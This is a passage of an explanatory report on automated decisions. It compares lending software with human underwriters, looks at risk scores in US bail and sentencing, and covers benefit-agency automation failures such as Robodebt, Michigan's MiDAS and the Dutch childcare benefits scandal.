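The gain in speed was small by comparison. Loan Prospector's early users closed home purchase loans 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders that used neither system, and refused applicants about 11 days sooner. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that automation mattered mainly because it changed the lending rules.

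That is a convincing account of what happened to borrowers and house prices, but it doesn't explain why lenders automated. Four days is a poor measure of the staff time saved, because the closing date of a house purchase often depends on when the buyer and seller can move. Nobody has to move for a refinancing, and Foote and colleagues found that lenders still processed those loans about 10 business days faster in the late 2010s than before 1995. A surge in refinancing applications was also what led so many lenders to adopt the software in 1998.

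Foote and colleagues doubt that the technology contributed much to the housing boom of the 2000s. They found that looser income limits changed lending in the 1990s mainly for people with low current incomes, such as young graduates who expected to earn more later. But during the boom, the average new mortgage grew at about the same rate for rich and poor borrowers. They attribute this to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, which would make people at every income level willing to borrow more.

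Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that Loan Prospector's rules increased borrowing at every income level, so one would expect growth at all of them if the software had contributed. They add that lenders adopted it gradually, which would have delayed the effect on prices. The first part of this reply is weaker, because their margin of error for the poorest quarter of borrowers is larger than the average effect, so these borrowers may have gained considerably more or less than others. The evidence for a local rise in prices up to 1996 is much stronger than their estimate of a 16 percent national rise by 2005. For the national estimate, they assume that later users of the software affected prices as much as the first ones did, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

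Both sides agree that the software changed who could borrow and how much. A lender that adopted Loan Prospector to cope with a rush of applications also adopted Freddie Mac's lending policy, including a formula the lender could not inspect.

### Did the machine make better loans?

Higher profits gave lenders another reason to rely on scores. In June 2001 a company that lent to car buyers with poor credit records began scoring its applicants. Until then, staff at its dealerships had questioned buyers, and everyone had to pay at least $600 up front. Afterwards the score determined which cars each buyer could finance and the minimum up-front payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest buyers.

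*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that profit rose by about $1,000 per loan after an auto lender adopted credit scoring, on loans averaging about $9,000. With high-risk buyers, the company gained because requiring a larger down payment put off many who would have defaulted. With low-risk buyers, it gained by lending more for better cars, at interest rates close to 30 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single company during an economic slowdown, so other changes may explain part of the increase. Some dealerships also remained much more profitable than others, which suggests that local managers still mattered, although control over loan terms moved to headquarters along with the scoring formula.

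Stronger evidence comes from one of the ten largest US car lenders, which randomly assigned about 2 million applications either to software that decided alone or to a human underwriter. About 140,000 loans resulted. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. This casts doubt on exception handling, which usually sends difficult cases to people.

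Part of the difference came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required a higher interest rate when a risky borrower's loan was more than 125 percent of the car's value. Human underwriters approved many loans just under that limit, where they could offer a lower rate and were more likely to win the customer from competing lenders. The lender paid them an average of $41 per contract, according to *Rise of the Machines*, a set of comments on the study (Indarte, 2021). Complex loans may have given them more room to bend the rules. If so, the lender could have gained some of the same profit by changing how it paid them.

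Indarte also notes that the data covered only applicants who received loans, so outsiders could not check whether the software and the underwriters had started with similar applicants. The data also can't show whether higher profit per loan meant higher total profit, since one side may have made fewer loans. According to Jansen and colleagues, the software also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more.

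Nobody reviewed the software's answers in that experiment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people can change them. They studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and got recommended credit limits from the same scoring company. A randomly chosen half got an on-screen slider to adjust each limit.

The suppliers with the slider had better results overall, but their credit risk improved detectably only for private firms with neither public accounts nor social media profiles, about which little was known. When suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to riskier credit but also to more sales. The suppliers may have wanted this trade-off, but the machine's recommendation was based only on credit risk.

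Encouraging reviewers to question an AI's recommendations may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions with this encouragement.

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses handed every decision to AI in 2021, then hired new loan officers in mid-2023 to make the final judgment again. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and the AI rejected too many applicants for the company to grow. Now an officer reads the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

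Chen and colleagues calculate that the officers' decisions earned slightly less on average than the AI's recommended terms would have, by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, although they earned more in 52 percent of cases. Officers improved on the AI when they learned something it lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayments. They did worse when they were tired, knew the borrower personally, or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The company seems to have brought people back because it wanted to make more loans than its model would approve, even though they were no better at judging risk.

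### When the past stopped being a guide

A scoring model learns from past borrowers, so a sudden change in people's circumstances can make it unreliable. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail*, using US car loans made before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. At the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, software handled a noticeably larger share of loans just above certain credit scores than just below them. Borrowers with almost the same score therefore had different chances of a person reviewing their application.

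Before the pandemic, the automated loans near these cut-offs defaulted no more often than the others. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, they were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. That estimate is hard to take literally, because only 2.7 percent of all loans in the sample defaulted in that time. It also applies only to borrowers for whom a few points on the credit score decided whether a person was involved. A broader comparison gives a more believable figure. The three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that automated everything than at lenders that used both software and people. Those lenders may have differed in other ways, but both comparisons link automation to a larger rise in defaults.

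The likely reason is that people reacted sooner. Government support during the pandemic had temporarily raised many borrowers' credit scores, and layoffs threatened workers in some industries more than others. Human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans, while the software kept lending as before, because nobody could retrain it until enough new borrowers had repaid or defaulted. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models.

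Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved some decisions back to people, but the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Their underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to take over decisions.

That may be one reason why car lenders have not all chosen the cheapest option. Capital One and Ford's finance company automate almost every decision, Nissan's finance company still has people underwrite more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank uses only people. The overall share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, although the technology improved. A lender that keeps underwriters partly as insurance against the next shock has to pay them even in years when software does the job at least as well.

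## Why have sentencing risk scores remained advice?

A person still normally makes the final decision in the US criminal justice system, even though risk algorithms are widespread. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey showing that every state used one somewhere in its system. Kentucky has used an algorithm to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Large American banks were adopting credit scores at about the same time. Courts, like banks, look like good candidates for automated decisions, because judges decide millions of broadly similar cases a year and there are long records of what defendants did next.

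### From a criminal record to a recommendation

American courts use risk scores mainly at two points. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions, such as cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out of jail. After a conviction, a judge decides the sentence. Bail is meant only to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime, while a sentence is also meant to punish the offender and deter other people.

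A simple tool works like a credit scorecard. Suppose it gives a defendant 2 points for being under 23, 3 points for having another charge pending and 1 point for each earlier conviction. A 20-year-old with a pending charge and one conviction scores 6. In past cases, 30 percent of people with 6 points were arrested again before trial, so that is his predicted risk. The county calls anyone with 5 points or more "high risk" and recommends cash bail for them. If it moved the line to 7 points, it would recommend releasing the same man without bail, although his predicted risk would still be 30 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

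The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use for bail, uses nine risk factors, which cover criminal history and age but leave out race and gender. Its designers calculated the points for each factor from about 750,000 past cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes its output as two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate set of rules turns these into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some courts use in sentencing, has far more inputs, and outsiders can't inspect its formula.

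### What the Loomis ruling allows

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after reading a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check how the software had calculated his score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. Under Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. According to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page by Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, Loomis lost because the trial judge had given such reasons.

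The ruling protects the judge's formal authority, but it does much less to show whether the judge or the score decides the sentence in practice. A judge who relies heavily on the score can nearly always cite the offender's criminal record as an independent reason, even though the record is also one of the score's main inputs. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever instructions judges received. If he is right, the score could in effect determine sentences even if every judge obeys the ruling.

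### Virginia's judges followed some of the advice

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could depart from the recommendations.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders with scores just above and below the cut-off. The two groups were nearly alike, but the tool recommended an alternative to jail or prison only for those below it. Those offenders were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for one.

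Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders not covered by the policy to account for other trends. The share of nonviolent offenders sent to jail or prison stayed the same, but judges shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones. That shift should have reduced crime if the scores gave judges new information. The researchers found no reliable fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

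Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often, so risk tools give them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the tool, young offenders' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12 percent, both relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may know that he is likely to reoffend. A more accurate score wouldn't change that judge's mind, because the disagreement is about what the offender deserves.

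In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that if judges had strictly followed the scores, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. The scores were also weak predictors of an individual's behaviour. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, although it could separate many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones.

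The sex offender tool only authorised longer sentences, but it had the unintended effect of lowering the average sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. In interviews, judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for locking up someone who would have been harmless.

### Does a recommendation bind in practice?

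Kentucky provides the best evidence that political cover matters. Its judges already had risk scores when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law added a recommendation not to set cash bail for anyone with a low or moderate score, but did not change how the state calculated the scores.

Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the recommendation didn't change. Decisions without cash bail rose by about 50 percent in the low and moderate groups. But the law also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendation may not explain the whole increase. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they hadn't, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between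 moderate and high risk.

A second check covered people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about them, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits another crime. Judges thus seem to weigh blame as the caseworkers described earlier do, even though judges have no manager to satisfy.

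These results support the view that a score creates a default that binds in practice, even if the law calls it advice. Albright cites two similar findings. When officials miscalculated the range that sentencing guidelines recommended, the mistakes changed the sentences. When the US immigration enforcement agency removed release recommendations from its software, its release rate fell by half, although the agency changed the software's predictions at the same time.

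In Kentucky, though, judges followed the default less over time. The Intercept (2020) describes research by Stevenson showing that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4. The release rate probably rose less than the share of people released without having to post bail because many defendants had paid their bail and gone home before the law changed.

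Albright's data end in 2013, so the two sets of findings are compatible. The recommendation changed many decisions at first, but judges could return to their old habits without penalty. The mortgage lenders described earlier, by contrast, gave up a guaranteed sale if they refused a loan that Freddie Mac's software had accepted.

Judges also applied the advice unevenly. According to Albright's slides on the Kentucky study, they departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A reformer could therefore argue for making the recommendations binding, so that the same score would at least lead to the same bail. Whether that would help black defendants depends on how harsh the recommendations are, and in Wisconsin they were harsher than the judge.

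### One judge, with and without the score

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests withholding the machine's answer in some cases to see how much it influences the reviewer. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has tried this. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge would see the PSA. Defendants didn't know which group they were in. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

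The percentages below come from their counts of the judge's decisions.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 76 percent of cases when shown its score and in 70 percent when not shown it. Seeing the score therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, so the 76 percent figure alone overstates the PSA's influence on the judge's decisions. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge rejected that recommendation almost half the time.

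The PSA score also didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it, and release as a mistake if the defendant then missed court or committed a crime. The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the score.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been final. Nobody knows how the defendants who received cash bail would have behaved without it, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. It would not clearly have prevented more crime or missed court dates.

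Which system is better then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missed court dates are the only concern, the data favour the judge when an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour the judge even if one crime is considered almost three times as bad as one unnecessary bail. Outside those ranges the comparison is inconclusive, and the data do not favour the PSA under any weighting.

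The Wisconsin trial and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues can both be right, because they tested different things. In the bail study, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. That study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so it tested how well they ranked defendants. The Wisconsin trial tested the recommendations as the county had set them, including the threshold for cash bail. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce worse decisions if the threshold is too strict. If a county made the score final, whoever set the threshold would have real authority over those decisions.

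The Wisconsin data were preliminary, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis of this trial covered only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is old by late-2026 standards, and it too was harsher than the judge. A newer model that could read the whole file might do better, but this trial doesn't show whether it would.

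### The case for letting the algorithm decide

The most influential argument for giving risk scores more than an advisory role comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. In their main analysis, "crime" means missing a court date, because New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight.

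Their method uses the fact that similar defendants come before lenient and strict judges. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80, and 10 of them miss court. The algorithm then chooses which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, based on who it considers riskiest. If 5 of those 10 had missed court, the algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with 7 missed court dates instead of 10. The comparison doesn't require guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm considers.

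For the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They calculated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities.

Other evidence supports the claim that algorithms predict better. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got the same result with the original data, but algorithms were more accurate in three other datasets. However, the participants weren't judges and had no defendant in front of them.

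A simulation assumes that someone carries out the algorithm's choices, but judges often don't. In Kentucky, releases rose about a ninth as much as they would have if judges had always followed the algorithm. Better predictions alone won't make judges follow it, so a state that wanted the simulated gains would have to take the final judgment away from them.

Stevenson and Doleac object that the simulation treats a judge who releases a risky defendant as having made a mistake, when the judge may have understood the risk and released him because he was 18. They therefore suspect that earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict. The objection is stronger for sentencing, where mercy is a legitimate aim, than for bail, where the legal question is mainly one of risk. But if judges are reluctant to jail teenagers at either stage, some of the predicted fall in crime would come from jailing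 people whom judges had deliberately spared.

### Why saving the judge's time matters so little

A judge's time costs little compared with what the decision can cost everyone else, whereas a loan officer's time cost a lot compared with the profit on a small loan. To take invented figures, suppose a bail ruling takes five minutes, which costs the court $25, and a wrong ruling costs $5,000 in jail bills or harm from crime. By the review condition set out earlier, the judge is worth keeping if he corrects at least one more error than he introduces in every 200 cases. The stakes are higher in sentencing, where a mistake can mean years in prison.

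If a judge introduces more errors than he corrects, accuracy is a reason to remove him from the decision. The savings in the New York simulation come from jailing fewer people rather than employing fewer judges. A county could therefore get most of those savings while keeping its judges, if it could persuade them to follow the advice.

Automating bail decisions may save little, even where judges work from written files much as loan officers do. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision through an online system without seeing the defendant. They use the same files to decide whether the police had good enough grounds for the arrest, a check that the US Constitution requires a judicial officer to make. A court that automated bail would still have to pay a judge to read the file.

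Speed matters more to the defendant, who may be in jail until someone decides. A tool that released low-risk people within an hour of arrest would spare them a night or a weekend there. Automating sentencing would save much less time, because most of the delay comes before the judge can decide, while lawyers prepare and the case waits for a court date.

Judges, who would have to give up the decision, also gain little from the savings. The county pays for the jail, and a defendant who is wrongly held can lose a job or a home. The judge's salary stays the same, but she answers to the public, in many states through elections. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) adds that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who uses it. A judge can therefore welcome a score as protection from blame for a decision she wants to make and still have good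 reason to keep the final decision herself.

### When the public can refuse

These scores became a public controversy when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). It reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk COMPAS rating. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true, because if police rearrest one group more often, a score that means the same thing for everyone will generally produce more false alarms in that group. Better software could reduce errors, but it couldn't fully satisfy both sides.

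The tools lost some of their natural supporters because of the dispute. Many people who wanted to end cash bail had seen risk scores as the replacement, because a judge who can't use money to secure a defendant's return needs another basis for releasing him. By 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted the tools, had withdrawn its support.

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Court staff would have released most people rated low risk before a judge saw them, while those rated high risk would have waited in jail for a hearing. This form of exception handling would have given the score the final judgment on many easy cases. The bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law, which was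 on the ballot as Proposition 25.

Some civil rights groups also campaigned against the law because they distrusted the scores. It is unclear from the result how many voters shared that concern and how many just wanted to keep cash bail. The statewide vote was an obstacle that lenders never faced, since no bank needed voters' approval to adopt credit scores.

American reformers who want to limit judges' discretion don't always need a score. A federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time (cited in Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*). The county settled the resulting lawsuit in 2019 by adopting a cashless bail policy for misdemeanours, which a court upheld in October 2026 (Nguyen 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). A general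 rule like this is as cheap and consistent as an algorithm, and voters and defendants can read it.

Risk scores have gained more power after sentencing, when prison officials make the decisions. The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, lets prisoners earn credits towards leaving prison early by taking part in approved programmes. Normally only those rated minimum or low risk can use the credits. A judge still sets the sentence, but the score can affect how much of it the prisoner spends in prison.

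## What happened when benefit agencies let software decide?

A benefits agency has more to gain from automation than a court does. It decides far more cases, pays its caseworkers from a fixed budget, and often runs short of staff when claims rise in a recession. Australia's welfare service, Centrelink, used to find about 300,000 cases a year in which a claimant's declared earnings did not match their tax record. It had enough staff to investigate only the riskiest 20,000, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the country's acting ombudsman (Glenn, 2017).

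Governments also press agencies to recover money. In Michigan, unemployment peaked at 15.3 percent around the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

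### From the caseworker to the system designer

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers change who exercises discretion, the freedom to choose how a general rule applies to a particular person. In a "street-level" agency, a caseworker meets the claimant and decides. In a "screen-level" agency, the caseworker types facts into software that limits the questions and answers. In a "system-level" agency, the software settles the cases, and the remaining staff build it, answer the public's questions or deal with complaints. Their examples include Dutch student grants and speeding fines.

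Discretion then moves to the people who turn the law into code. Suppose a law penalises claimants who knowingly give false information. A caseworker can ask a claimant what happened, but a designer has to choose in advance which recorded facts will count as evidence that a claimant knew. A bank's managers make a similar choice when they set a cut-off for loans, but the bank is free to lend as it likes. Benefit rules come from a legislature, so a designer who misreads one in effect changes the law for every claimant.

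Such mistakes can also last. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes Australia's Royal Commission, which called the country's system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until someone changed the code.

### Robodebt

Before 2015, a Centrelink officer who suspected an overpayment asked the claimant for payslips. If the claimant didn't provide them, the officer usually got pay records from the employer using legal powers. The officer could estimate fortnightly earnings from a yearly total only after trying every other way of finding the real figures.

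According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Australia's Robodebt scheme began requiring claimants to find and enter their own pay records, for periods up to six years earlier. If they didn't, the software averaged their earnings from tax data. The benefits agency Centrelink went from about 20,000 investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

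A hypothetical fruit packer illustrates the effect of averaging. She stays on one employer's books all year, but earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She claims benefits only when she has no work. The benefit in this example is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She truthfully declares no earnings for the 13 fortnights without work and receives A$7,800.

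Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. With that income, her benefit would have been

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150 a fortnight

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850. In the scheme's early months it could also add a 10 percent recovery fee, bringing the bill to A$6,435. She owes nothing, because averaging has moved earnings from fortnights when she claimed no benefits into fortnights when she did. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone with a steady wage, so the errors fell mainly on people with irregular work. Glenn notes that averaging also helped some claimants by making their debts look smaller.

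The Australian government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which counts income fortnight by fortnight. The proposal to Cabinet avoided this problem by not mentioning averaging. A tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, more than four years after it began.

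The government paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered thousands of documents, some of which supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million more, including compensation for some close relatives of people whose deaths the debts contributed to. The last payments are due in 2028.

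The scheme also lost A$565 million. It cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, according to the commission's accounts, quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* (2023). The second settlement could roughly double the loss, to A$1.1 billion.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's agency spent $44.4 million on its system, MiDAS, and hoped to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. A contractor also recommended automation to change an agency culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought the consequences too harsh. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* quotes that advice and describes how the system worked from October 2013:

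1. The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't list them by week, it spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks she spent on benefits.
2. It sent her a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Because the system looked back six years, many people had moved or no longer checked the account.
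3. If she didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it found that she had committed fraud. It reached the same finding if she ticked "I needed the money" as her reason for claiming, even if she also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

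One claimant who didn't return the questionnaire faced a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. It then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The results below are from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, which the agency published in 2017.

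| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70 percent. In most of those cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Fraud legally required intent, which the software had no way to establish.

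The error rate in the table is half as high for cases involving investigators, but their involvement may not be the reason. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Investigators also used some of the same rules as the software. Partway through the review, the agency reported that 72 percent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

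It is unclear how many findings the software made alone. The review's figures imply 64 percent, but the agency had estimated in the earlier lawsuit that only about 14.8 percent were potentially automatic. The definitions may differ. Staff sometimes only clicked to record that a claimant hadn't replied, which could count as human involvement under one definition but not another.

The agency set out to refund $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

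### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software took over choosing whom to suspect, but staff still made the decisions. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013, a risk model scored applications, and those with the highest scores went to an employee for review. The employee didn't learn why the model had picked those applications.

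For some years the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff also treated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters because the parents used the same childcare agency, and staff didn't need an algorithm to do this.

Under the most damaging rule, the tax authority could demand a family's entire benefit back if the family couldn't prove it had paid its full share of the childcare costs. For example, a family that received €9,000 and had to pay €1,000 itself, but could prove only €800 of that, could have to repay the whole €9,000 rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €200. Parents the authority accused of serious fault or intent also had trouble getting a payment plan. The government expected the recovered money to cover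 the cost of the tougher checks.

The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, or more than €1.2 billion in total, and the whole compensation effort costs several times that.

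### Was the software at fault?

Australia's Royal Commission called the removal of people from the Robodebt process "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But Centrelink staff first applied the new approach by hand, to 100,000 cases from July 2015, while developers built the software to automate it. Those debts had the same legal flaw, because income averaging made the debts unlawful. Australian law already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions.

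The software also did what its designers told it to do. Glenn examined its rules in 2017 and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. That reasonably described the calculation, but it didn't settle whether the department could lawfully use a yearly total in place of fortnightly earnings. A technical audit can miss this kind of fault because the program meets its specification.

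Automation made the bad rule much more harmful. When each case needed an officer, Centrelink could pursue 20,000 people a year, and it chose the ones most likely to owe money. Once an extra case cost almost nothing, it planned to pursue 783,000 in a year, including many whom no officer would have thought worth investigating. In Michigan, automation also bypassed employees who were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. Their reluctance may have let some fraud through, but it also protected people who had only failed to answer a letter.

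Michigan's legislature also made benefits harder to get, separately from the fraud software. It restricted eligibility two years before MiDAS started, and the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019, according to Bridge Michigan. Automatic fraud findings ended in 2015, so they can't explain the whole fall. Steve Gray, who helped expose the false accusations and later ran the agency, thought the low rate was "baked into the system".

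In the Dutch case, the law and its interpretation caused most of the harm. A fairer risk model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a family with €200 of missing receipts would still have owed €9,000. Because of the model, people without Dutch nationality received a disproportionate share of this harsh treatment.

### Where automatic decisions worked

While Robodebt was producing false debts, another automated Centrelink system was calculating benefits with far less trouble. Claimants report their earnings for the past fortnight online or by phone, and the software sets their payment for that fortnight. Meers and colleagues point out that these people are current claimants, know they will need their payslips, and report on a period they can remember. The law and the agency are the same as in Robodebt, but this software has the earnings figure the law requires.

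In 2017, the Swedish town of Trelleborg automated decisions on social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who can't support themselves. Recipients must reapply every month. The software compares their reported income with official records and with a standard amount for their household, which caseworkers used to do by hand. The town cut the number of caseworkers on this task from 11 to 3 and moved others to helping people find work. Applicants who once waited days could get an answer within a day.

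Monthly applications limit the damage from a mistake. Someone the software wrongly refuses finds out within weeks, when she still has the documents, whereas a Robodebt letter could arrive years later. But much of the evidence for Trelleborg's success comes from the town itself, and a journalist had to go to court to see the program's code. When another Swedish municipality, Kungsbacka, tried to copy the model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers resigned, objecting that claimants' needs don't always fit a formula.

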